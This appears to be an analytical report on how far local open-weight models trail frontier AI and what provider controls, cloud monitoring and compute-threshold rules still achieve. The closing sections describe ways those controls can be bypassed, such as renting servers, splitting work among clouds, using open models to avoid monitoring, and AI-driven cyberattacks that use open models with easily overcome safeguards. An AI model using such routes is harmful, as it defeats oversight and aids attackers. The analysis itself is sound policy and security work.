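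Estimates of the cost per completed task differ. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses measurements from Artificial Analysis and finds that a given level of capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. Zhu used the same firm's token counts and could not establish that the price per task fell at all, because whether it rose or fell depends on which of three versions of Zhu's index is used. Artificial Analysis had measured the counts only once, in summer 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. The index also covers only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, so it can't show whether the 13-fold figure is wrong.

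Even a reliable figure for cost per task would leave out some of the expense of long work. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and predicted that costs would fall much more slowly once these are included. Someone who runs an agent at home has to do the same checking. If a cheaper model fails twice as often on a ten-hour job, the repeated runs and lost time may outweigh the savings from its lower cost per token.

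## How far local models trail the frontier

Researchers measure a model's lag as the time between its release and that of the first frontier model that scored at least as high. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were about three to six months behind, but most of them need a server. The best model known to fit on a gaming graphics card was about nine months behind when it came out in August 2026.

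### Open-weight models of any size

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when Moonshot AI published its weights in early November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, matched Claude Fable 5 and was 177 days behind. The frontier model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

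Earlier flagships had similar lags at release: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind those models is probably longer.

Other estimates are close to these. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four in May 2026. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated 4.4 months in a September 2026 report, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. But Mozilla based its estimate on METR's time horizons, so the figure suggests that large open models are no further behind on long software tasks than on general benchmarks.

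The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

None of this helps much at home, because Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 gigabytes at 4 bits, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than twice as large. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* also explains that the Progress Index uses each model's highest-scoring effort setting. The 93-day lag therefore applies to someone who can run the model on a server with no limit on its reasoning time.

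GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, is a borderline local model. Its 753 billion parameters take up about 377 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on a 512-gigabyte Mac Studio. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it 3.4 months behind the frontier on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The same comparison on Epoch AI's index gives seven months. Any single estimate could easily be off by a few months, because another index would have ranked the models differently.

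### Models that fit on one graphics card

Epoch AI's August 2025 study used four measures and found that models that run on a single RTX 5090 lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The reference site Longterm Wiki lists the lag on each measure.

| Measure | What it tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 7 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7 months |
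| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks | 6 months |
| LMArena | People's votes between two anonymous answers | 12 months |

For example, the Korean model EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, according to data Epoch AI published with the study. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

The lag was longest on LMArena, the only one of the four based entirely on user preferences. This fits Epoch AI's warning about small models tuned to benchmarks, though developers can also tune a model to win votes. The study did not include any long agent tasks.

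Workstations and large laptops can hold bigger models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Its score on the Intelligence Index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10. The 2026 model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits only when many of its weights are compressed to roughly 2 bits each, and 47 may be the score of the uncompressed version.

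### Checking the scores of Qwen3.8-27B

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a way to update the 2025 estimate. It gives more weight to the benchmarks that best separate strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

In an online discussion that Local Model Watch summarises, one user gave Qwen3.8-27B a score of 153 and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, 152. On those figures, a model for a home computer had overtaken one of the best closed models within nine months.

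The figures are only partly confirmed. In data that Epoch AI downloaded on September 1, 2026, Opus 4.5 scores 150, with a 90% range of 148 to 152.7. Qwen3.8-27B is missing, probably because it came out only two weeks earlier. The user may have copied both numbers from a later version, since Epoch AI recalculates all scores as new results come in. The user's score of 144 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B matches Epoch AI's index page for the hosted version of that model, *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*.

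If the score of 153 is right, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first frontier model to reach that level, on November 18, 2025. That was six days before Opus 4.5, so the mistake about Opus hardly matters. Qwen3.8-27B followed on August 14, 2026, 269 days (just under nine months) after Gemini 3 Pro. The gap would be the same for any score between 150.3 and 153, because the previous record was GPT-5 Pro's 150.3.

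The lag has since grown, as Raschka's figure for Kimi did. By December 5, 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had been out for more than a year. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on December 4. It scored five points higher than Qwen3.8-27B on Artificial Analysis' current index, so it has probably shortened the lag again.

*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. Qwen3.8-27B, released two months after GLM-5.2, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point below GLM-5.2 (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). On benchmark scores, the forecast came true more than a year early, though the smaller model may not be as useful.

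### Whether reasoning models have widened the gap

If inference scaling keeps capability in data centers, local models should have fallen further behind since September 2024, when o1 appeared. Epoch AI's data allow a rough test. The table applies the look-back method to models that fit on a 32-gigabyte graphics card when quantized to 4 bits. The last column compares each local model with the best model available on the day the local one came out.

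| Local model | Released | Score | First frontier model at that level | Lag in months | Points behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 | 8 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | December 2024 | 131 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 | 6 |
| Magistral Small (24 billion) | June 2025 | 134 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 9 | 13 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 137 | o1, December 2024 | 8 | 11 |
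| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | 144 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145 | o3, April 2025 | 12 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 153 (unconfirmed) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 9 | 9 |

The lag in months shows no clear trend. It was 15 months and then 3 in 2024, and between 8 and 12 afterwards. Phi-4's 3-month lag is partly luck, because it scored one point more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a score one point lower would have nearly doubled the lag. The data also leave out some strong small models from 2025, such as QwQ-32B, and including them might have shortened that year's lags.

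Local models trailed the frontier by 6 to 8 points in 2024 and have trailed by 9 to 14 points since. The gap in points can widen even if the lag in time does not, because the frontier is moving faster. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points per year, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning. With that change in pace, the gap from a nine-month lag rises from 4.5 points to 10.5.

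It is less certain what those points mean for work. When Epoch AI introduced the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the best frontier model in 2024 could handle tasks two to three times as long as the best local model could, and since then the ratio has been about 3.5 to 7. METR's recent figures give a similar result. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model nine months behind can handle tasks less than a fifth as long.

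By late 2026, the difference may have been even larger. The highest score on Epoch AI's page for the hosted Qwen3.5 model is 173, 20 points above the reported score of Qwen3.8-27B. Epoch AI's trend line predicted only about 169 for early December. Qwen4-35B-A3B may have closed part of the gap.

Large open-weight models are a useful comparison because they can use as much computation as a server supplies. Their average distance from the frontier hardly changed, going from 7 points in October 2025 to 8 in the first five months of 2026. yaroslavvb's chart shows their lag peaking at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then shrinking to between 2 and 3.5 months once several Chinese companies were releasing strong models. A speaker from Artificial Analysis, in a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, puts the lag at three to nine months since mid-2023,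 with open models keeping pace.

However, the 2024 peak in the gap depends on the index. DeepSeek V3 was only three and a half months behind on Epoch AI's index. But neither index suggests that reasoning models have left large open models permanently further behind.

Small models have lost ground in points while large open ones have mostly kept up, which is roughly what the data-center thesis predicts. But this is weak support, because only one small model in the table, Gemma 2 27B, came out before o1, and faster progress at the frontier from better training would widen the gap in the same way. The index scores also don't depend on how long a model takes to run at home, so they can't directly measure the disadvantage the thesis is about.

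### Long tasks and limited time

A test of the thesis should compare tasks that need little computation with tasks that need a lot. Alibaba's own results for Qwen3.8-27B, given earlier, show no simple pattern. Relative to Claude Opus 4.6, the model did worst on the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam and best on OSWorld-Verified, an agent test.

Three tests of agent work, covering professional tasks, command-line work and banking support, make up half the weight of the Intelligence Index on which the model scored 52 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap closed model, also scored 52. A local model can therefore match a cheap closed model on agent tasks of moderate length if it has no time limit.

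Artificial Analysis has since adopted a harder index, in which five of the nine tests are agent tasks. Its results for four settings of Qwen3.8-27B show how much of the score depends on long reasoning. The time per task is an average for the model when a company hosts it. The last two columns are estimates, calculated by multiplying that time by the hosted speed to get the number of tokens, then dividing by 15 to 30 tokens per second, the speeds Willison measured on a high-end laptop and a DGX Spark.

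| Reasoning effort | Score | Minutes per task, hosted | Output tokens per task | Minutes per task at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high | 20 | 28.8 | 111,000 | 61–123 |
| Medium | 18 | 23.3 | 88,000 | 49–98 |
| Low | 16 | 19.7 | 80,000 | 45–89 |
| None | 10 | 13.3 | 45,000 | 25–50 |

An owner who can wait two hours per task gets the full score of 20. With a half-hour limit, only the setting without reasoning would finish an average task, and only at the faster of the two speeds. The limit would halve the score, even though the model is the same. A faster machine such as an RTX 5090 avoids most of this loss, since it could roughly match the hosted speed while the context is short.

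This is the most direct evidence that run-time computation limits local models, but the limit is modest, since doubling the score takes only two and a half times as many tokens. A home machine would fall much further behind on a project for dozens of agents, which is far longer than an index task.

Published comparisons generally don't limit how many tokens each model can use, which makes small models look better. Equal token budgets would separate a model's skill from the amount it writes. A commenter on anana_'s post *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis* estimated that Qwen used 2.3 times as many tokens as Luna to reach the same score. If that is right, Qwen would have scored lower than Luna with only as many tokens as Luna used.

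The investor Tunguz saw the same pattern on 25 short tasks, such as summarising articles and researching startups. A judging model gave the hosted DeepSeek V4 Flash and a local Qwen3.8-27B the same average score, 8.0 out of 9. DeepSeek used 159 tokens and about a second per task, while Qwen used 369 tokens and seven seconds. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 7.9 with 1,143 tokens. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal differences between the models, and DeepSeek V4 Flash isn't a frontier model. For work this short, the extra tokens made the user wait only a few seconds longer.

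### How training for benchmarks shortens the apparent lag

A developer can raise a benchmark score without improving the model as much at other work, usually by training on problems that closely resemble the test. Test questions may also leak into the training data, and developers can choose which results to publish.

Ellis, who runs a small software company, gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, which consists of issues from open-source Python projects whose code mostly runs one step at a time. His company uses another language, Go, to write systems that run many processes at once, so a model trained heavily on Python repairs may help him much less than he would expect from its score.

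Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2% on that benchmark and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%. The local model therefore failed on 22.8% of the issues, twice Opus's 11.4%, which leaves its users with twice as many failures to find and repair. Some people have described local models as only about 12% behind based on the same scores.

A slightly inflated benchmark score can make a model's lag look months shorter than it is. If benchmark training had added 5 points to Qwen3.8-27B's score on Epoch AI's index, its true score would be 148. GPT-5 passed that level in August 2025, so the lag would be just over 12 months instead of 9. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do, so its index may understate the gap. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by running many tests itself and using independent leaderboards.

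Some users believe the inflation is large. *Now we have independent numbers*, a post on Qwen3.8-27B's download page, rejects the score of 52 and predicts that the model would rank far below larger ones in a vote by users, but it offers no measurements.

The results on Artificial Analysis' newer index are better evidence. The firm changed its tests in October 2026, two months after Qwen3.8-27B came out, and the model still scored 20, against a median of 11 for comparable models, so tuning to the older tests can't explain all of its lead over other small models. Its apparent equality with models 28 to 60 times its size is more doubtful.

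### Reports from daily use

Developers' accounts of local agents are weaker evidence than benchmarks. People who buy expensive hardware and write about it aren't typical users, they rarely run the same task on a frontier model, and they use different machines and different compressed versions of the models. But they notice problems that a final score doesn't show.

The most common complaint about local models is that they are slow. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. At the default reasoning effort, it wrote 22,276 reasoning tokens and took 21 minutes. The drawing was the best he had seen from a local model, but he did not think it was worth the wait. With reasoning off, the model finished in just over two minutes but drew the bicycle badly. He also had it build a small web page that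 draws boxes around objects in photographs. The version made with reasoning worked on the first attempt, while the one made without it put the boxes in the wrong place.

Willison recommends starting with low effort or none. A setting that lets the model predict several tokens at a time made it about 72% faster on his DGX Spark. As a coding agent, it explained how part of a large project worked, then wrote and tested a program to convert a file. He thinks the model would have competed with the best closed models a year earlier, a somewhat longer lag than the nine months from Epoch AI's index. Only its slow speed kept him from using it every day.

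Which local model to use depends on the machine. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, Sagrista reports 35 to 40 tokens per second from a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that doesn't fit entirely on his graphics card. A dense 27-billion-parameter model runs at about 4.5 tokens per second, which he finds almost unusable. He says the faster model plans and carries out tasks efficiently but tends to overthink.

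Other users limit what they ask of local models. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily in mid-2026. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he calls it very capable but says he gives it "small mundane tasks". Ellis reports that his workstation card paid for itself within two or three months, but he couldn't trust the same generation of models to work unsupervised because they fell into endless loops and made things up. Both accounts predate Qwen3.8-27B. The frequency of faulty tool calls varies more from model to model. In the tests described earlier, a compressed Gemma model often called tools that didn't exist, while Qwen3.6-27B rarely did.

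Opinions of large open models have improved more clearly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it was only about four months behind on benchmarks. It says GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. So the practical lag of large open models may have shrunk even while their benchmark lag stayed the same.

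Slow hardware is a bigger problem for small models because they need supervision. An owner can make up for a slow machine by running it overnight, but only if the agent can be trusted alone for that long. If someone has to check every few steps, a ten-hour task at home takes up much of that person's day.

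## What provider controls still reach

Provider controls, such as identity checks, refusals and account bans, work only where the company running the model can see the requests. If the best results need a data center, more AI use might stay under these controls, and it would then matter less if a developer published a model's weights or someone stole them.

### What free weights save

In February 2025, Ord argued for this conclusion with a scenario in which the training compute of frontier models levels off while the compute used per task grows a hundredfold. Given how heavily people use leading models, running them would then cost far more than training them. Free weights remove only the training cost, so they would save a large user relatively little. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord described the position of open-weight users as "bring your own compute".

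Training doesn't seem to have levelled off. DeepSeek-R1 had 671 billion parameters in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. People who download the newer model benefit from the extra training without paying for it, even if they need more computation for each task.

The claim about costs depends on how many tasks the user has:

share of total cost saved = F ÷ (F + N × c)

Here F is the cost of training the model, N is the number of tasks, and c is the cost of running one. Suppose training costs $300 million and each task costs $80, the earlier estimate for a 27-hour software task. A company with 370 million tasks saves only 1% by getting the weights for free. Someone with 100 tasks pays $8,000 instead of more than $300 million. Even if each task cost a hundred times as much, that person would save over 99%.

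Few people would train their own model. Most would pay a provider, so free weights would save them at most the provider's profit margin. But a provider can refuse some customers, and for them the weights are valuable because they make the task possible. Ord's cost comparison doesn't include that value.

The version GovAI published in October 2025 is more cautious. In addition to the change described earlier, Ord now says that inference scaling "somewhat" reduces the value of keeping weights secure. He adds an exception for people who need very good results on only a few tasks, such as finding information that would help them obtain chemical or biological weapons. They can use a lot of computation on each task, so more models are good enough for their purpose.

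This exception has limits, because someone without expertise may not recognise the right answer among a hundred attempts, and a model can't do some tasks however long it runs. Ord was unsure how much the exception matters. He told 80,000 Hours that anyone with enough computing power to boost a small model that far could have trained their own. That is true of someone who needs the power permanently, but a person with only a few tasks can rent it for a day.

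### When the gains end up in the weights

Ord's argument reverses if developers spend the extra computation during training. A developer can let a model reason at length, train a new model to give equally good answers with less reasoning, and repeat the process. Each round moves some of the benefit of run-time computation into the weights, as distillation does for small models.

Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It combined a trained model with a search through possible moves. The combination played better than the model alone, so DeepMind trained the model to predict the combination's moves, then used the improved model to guide the next search. After 40 days, the program was rated 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, it was still rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

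A thief who copied the final weights would therefore have had a professional-level player that needed very little computation per move, but superhuman play still required the search. If language models develop in the same way, anyone who downloads the weights will get a lot of ability, and those who run the same weights on large servers will get more.

In October 2025, Ord cautioned that no company had shown that repeated rounds of this process work for language models. The process could also make progress harder to follow, because a company could greatly improve its internal models without releasing them. The EU's AI Act counts this computation towards its training threshold, but Ord notes that the Act's oversight begins only when a company puts the model on the EU market.

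### High costs as a barrier to misuse

Anton Leicht's *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, written between OpenAI's announcement of o3 and its release, argues more directly that expensive inference protects the public. In the usual misuse scenarios, he argues, criminals and extremists have strong motives but little money. They would use a cheap model on their own computer, but they wouldn't pay for a large computing system. If the best results require one, he reasons, they have to go to a handful of companies that defend their models well, face legal liability and have commercial reasons to keep criminals out.

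Leicht expected this protection to be temporary because costs would fall, and he worried that lawmakers would treat it as permanent. For example, they might exempt open-weight models from a law meant to cover risks several years away. Ord is less sure that costs will keep falling. He told 80,000 Hours that they will eventually stop falling, possibly while some abilities are still too expensive for almost every use.

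Leicht also saw a danger in this protection. If every top-quality answer has to come from a few large computing clusters, a government can watch or restrict everyone by controlling those clusters. Governments rarely give up such powers, so the surveillance could continue after the reason for it is gone.

Ord expects customer checks, data-center monitoring and export controls to become less effective. Training a large model works best with all the chips in one place, but companies can spread inference over many sites, so more companies can supply it. Ord's conclusion seems to contradict Leicht's because they make different comparisons. Leicht says there are far fewer servers that can run a frontier-sized model than laptops that can run a small one. Ord compares those servers with the clusters that can train a frontier-sized model, which are much rarer.

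Leicht also assumes that the best models are available only from companies that monitor their use. That assumption fails when anyone can download a near-frontier model and rent a server to run it.

### Rules based on training compute

Several laws identify potentially dangerous models by the computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares such rules and finds that none imposes any duty tied to inference.

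*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, 2026) argues that developers can therefore reach frontier performance without crossing a training-compute threshold, by giving a model trained with less compute a long time to reason. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 but took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold.

The example doesn't show how much of R1's success came from long reasoning and how much from efficient training. Other estimates suggest that reasoning could account for a difference of this size. MIRI reports that on some science and mathematics tests, reasoning models matched non-reasoning models trained with ten times as much compute. A tenfold gain would make R1 equivalent to a model trained with 3.5 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold.

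For larger increases, Ord's February version uses roughly the exchange rate between training and inference given earlier:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times the usual computation per task scores 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, close to the 27 of a model trained with 10^27. This assumes that the gains don't level off first. In February Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to make training thresholds unusable. By October he thought it only complicated them, since the most capable models would probably still be trained with a lot of compute.

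Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they allow per request, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. EU rules already cover part of this. According to Ord, the code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to take inference compute into account.

These measures suit models that a developer runs itself. Caparelli Piochi accepts that a declared budget means little for an open-weight model, and proposes that the developer publish the information with the model instead. The developer can test the model with a very large budget before release, but cannot stop users from exceeding that budget.

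### What it costs to rent a server

DeepSeek V4 Pro, with about 1.6 trillion parameters, runs on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. Rental prices depend on the chip, contract length and current demand, with a plausible range of $3 to $10 per chip per hour. The estimates below assume $5 per chip, or $40 an hour for the server.

In the earlier example, 100 agents wrote 2 million tokens each at 50 tokens per second and finished in 11 hours. Renting one server for that long costs about $450, or between $270 and $890 depending on the rental price. SemiAnalysis ran 384 coding sessions at once on eight B300s, so one server could probably handle 100 agents, although they might write more slowly than 50 tokens per second. At half that speed, the job would take 22 hours and cost about $900.

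A home machine would need 46 days to do the job in a single stream. Two Mac Studios that can hold the model cost about $44,600, enough to rent the server around the clock for more than six weeks. For a few large jobs, renting is faster and much cheaper than buying.

A small organisation can also afford longer projects. Running a team of agents for 24 days, as Axiom Math did, would cost about $23,000 on one rented server. Kimi K3.1 Pro is nearly twice the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro and might need two servers, which would double the price. The results would be worse than Axiom Math's if the open model were weaker than the one Axiom used, but no developer could refuse the requests.

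An organisation can also buy a server and run it in its own building, so that not even a cloud company is involved. Leicht argues similarly that a government relying on imported open models needs its own computing infrastructure to make full use of them.

### What cloud companies check

Cloud companies already know who pays them, and governments have begun to add requirements, mostly about foreign customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a proposed US rule that would require cloud companies to vet foreign users because of cyber risks.

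A narrower US rule took effect on November 19, 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around chip export limits by using data centers in third countries. Because the licence requirement depends on where the customer is based and how much computing power it gets, it wouldn't cover a criminal in an unrestricted country who rents one server for an evening.

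Proposals for closer checks have trouble with small users too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that cloud companies calculate each customer's total use and report it to the government twice a year:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

If each chip in the rented server can perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second and runs at 30% of its peak, the 11-hour job takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, a fifty-thousandth of the EU's training threshold. Even the 24-day project takes about 10^22, a thousandth of the threshold. A reporting limit low enough to cover either would also cover many ordinary customers. Customers could also divide their work among several cloud companies, so the proposal calls for a system that lets those companies share information.

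Unusual patterns of use may be no easier to spot. Ord told 80,000 Hours that one person using a million times the normal computation on a single task uses only as much as a million ordinary users. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that cloud companies could look for anomalies in inference use, for example to detect people searching for software vulnerabilities. But it adds that this kind of misuse probably won't need enough computation to stand out.

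*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that monitoring can currently distinguish inference from training by the pattern of computation, though this may become harder. A cloud company could use such monitoring to tell that a customer is running a model, but not why.

A cloud company would have to inspect a customer's data to learn what the customer is using its machines for. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes systems that keep and examine records only when an automatic filter finds strong signs of misuse. Privacy rules may prevent such inspection, and so may confidential computing, which customers want for good reasons. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already offer this technology, which prevents the cloud company from reading data while a rented machine processes it. According to *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026),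 the company still controls how the machine is set up and may allow only approved software. It could in principle refuse to load certain models, but blocking popular open-weight models would also shut out legitimate customers.

### Which uses still need large servers

The number of tasks and the computation each one takes determine how much a use depends on large servers. In the table, a small task needs fewer than a million generated tokens, and a large one needs 100 million or more. The table applies only if an open-weight model is good enough for the work and fits on the machine.

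| Number of tasks | Size of each task | Example | Where the work can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Small | Fixing a fault in a program | A home machine, within hours |
| Many | Small | Sorting or translating a large archive | One or more home machines, over days |
| Few | Large | One difficult proof or a large software project | A rented server, often within a day or two, or a home machine over weeks or months |
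| Many | Large | A research programme with hundreds of projects | Many servers |

Generating a high volume of text doesn't by itself require a data center. An RTX 5090 that runs a 27-billion-parameter model in 16 streams can generate at most 82 million tokens a day, enough for about 160,000 texts of 500 tokens.

Uses that combine many tasks with a lot of computation for each stay on large servers. At 50 tokens per second, a home machine would need 126 years to generate the tokens for a thousand projects of 200 million tokens each. Fifteen rented servers could do it in about a month for around $450,000. A customer on that scale is much easier for a cloud company to notice. Even a single task needs servers if it is due within hours, because a home machine could take weeks to finish it.

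Even for these uses, a developer's refusal stops a user only if the user needs a closed model. In general abilities, closed models lead open ones by a few months.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Recent computer crime is a real-world test of these arguments. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which describes a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined agent software, built by developers for testing an organisation's defences, with cheap open models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The agency found that the attackers exploited only known types of weakness. Agents found these weaknesses faster and searched more thoroughly than people, at low cost.

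These attacks have many targets, and at least some use little computation per target. In CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker gave an agent very basic instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. At 50 tokens per second, a model can write no more than 270,000 tokens in that time, well within the capacity of a home machine. The analyst said that many attackers use older open models, such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

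The protection Leicht described has therefore largely disappeared for this kind of attack, less than two years after he wrote about it. Attackers didn't need frontier performance, so the cost of frontier inference was no barrier. The case also resembles one of Caparelli Piochi's examples, in which a model seems harmless when it answers a single request but becomes dangerous as an agent that can run code and keep retrying.

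Some attackers pay resellers for stolen or disguised access to closed models, which suggests that open models don't meet all their needs. They may want better results or find an online service easier to use. Their requests still reach the provider's servers, so even though its identity checks have failed, the provider can detect suspicious requests and close the account. It is hard to know how much a crackdown on resellers would help without a breakdown of how many attackers used each route.

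Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic can only detect misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. A fall in detected misuse could therefore mean that a provider's controls are working, or that attackers have switched to other models.

Provider controls matter more for the hardest attacks. On December 1, 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre reported that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's most difficult simulated network, which contained no planted flaw. The Centre called this a significant step up in capability, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If the most capable models remain closed, their developers can decide who uses such abilities until open models catch up. Epoch AI puts the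 open models' lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, and Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the closed ones. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, expects providers' restrictions to fail in the long term, partly because small open models can run on people's own computers.

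Defenders can use a delay of several months to find and repair weaknesses before more attackers have the same tools. Those repairs work wherever the attacker's model runs. The National Cyber Security Centre says good security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Current agent software also makes so many attempts that it is easy to detect, although the agency warns that future versions may be stealthier.
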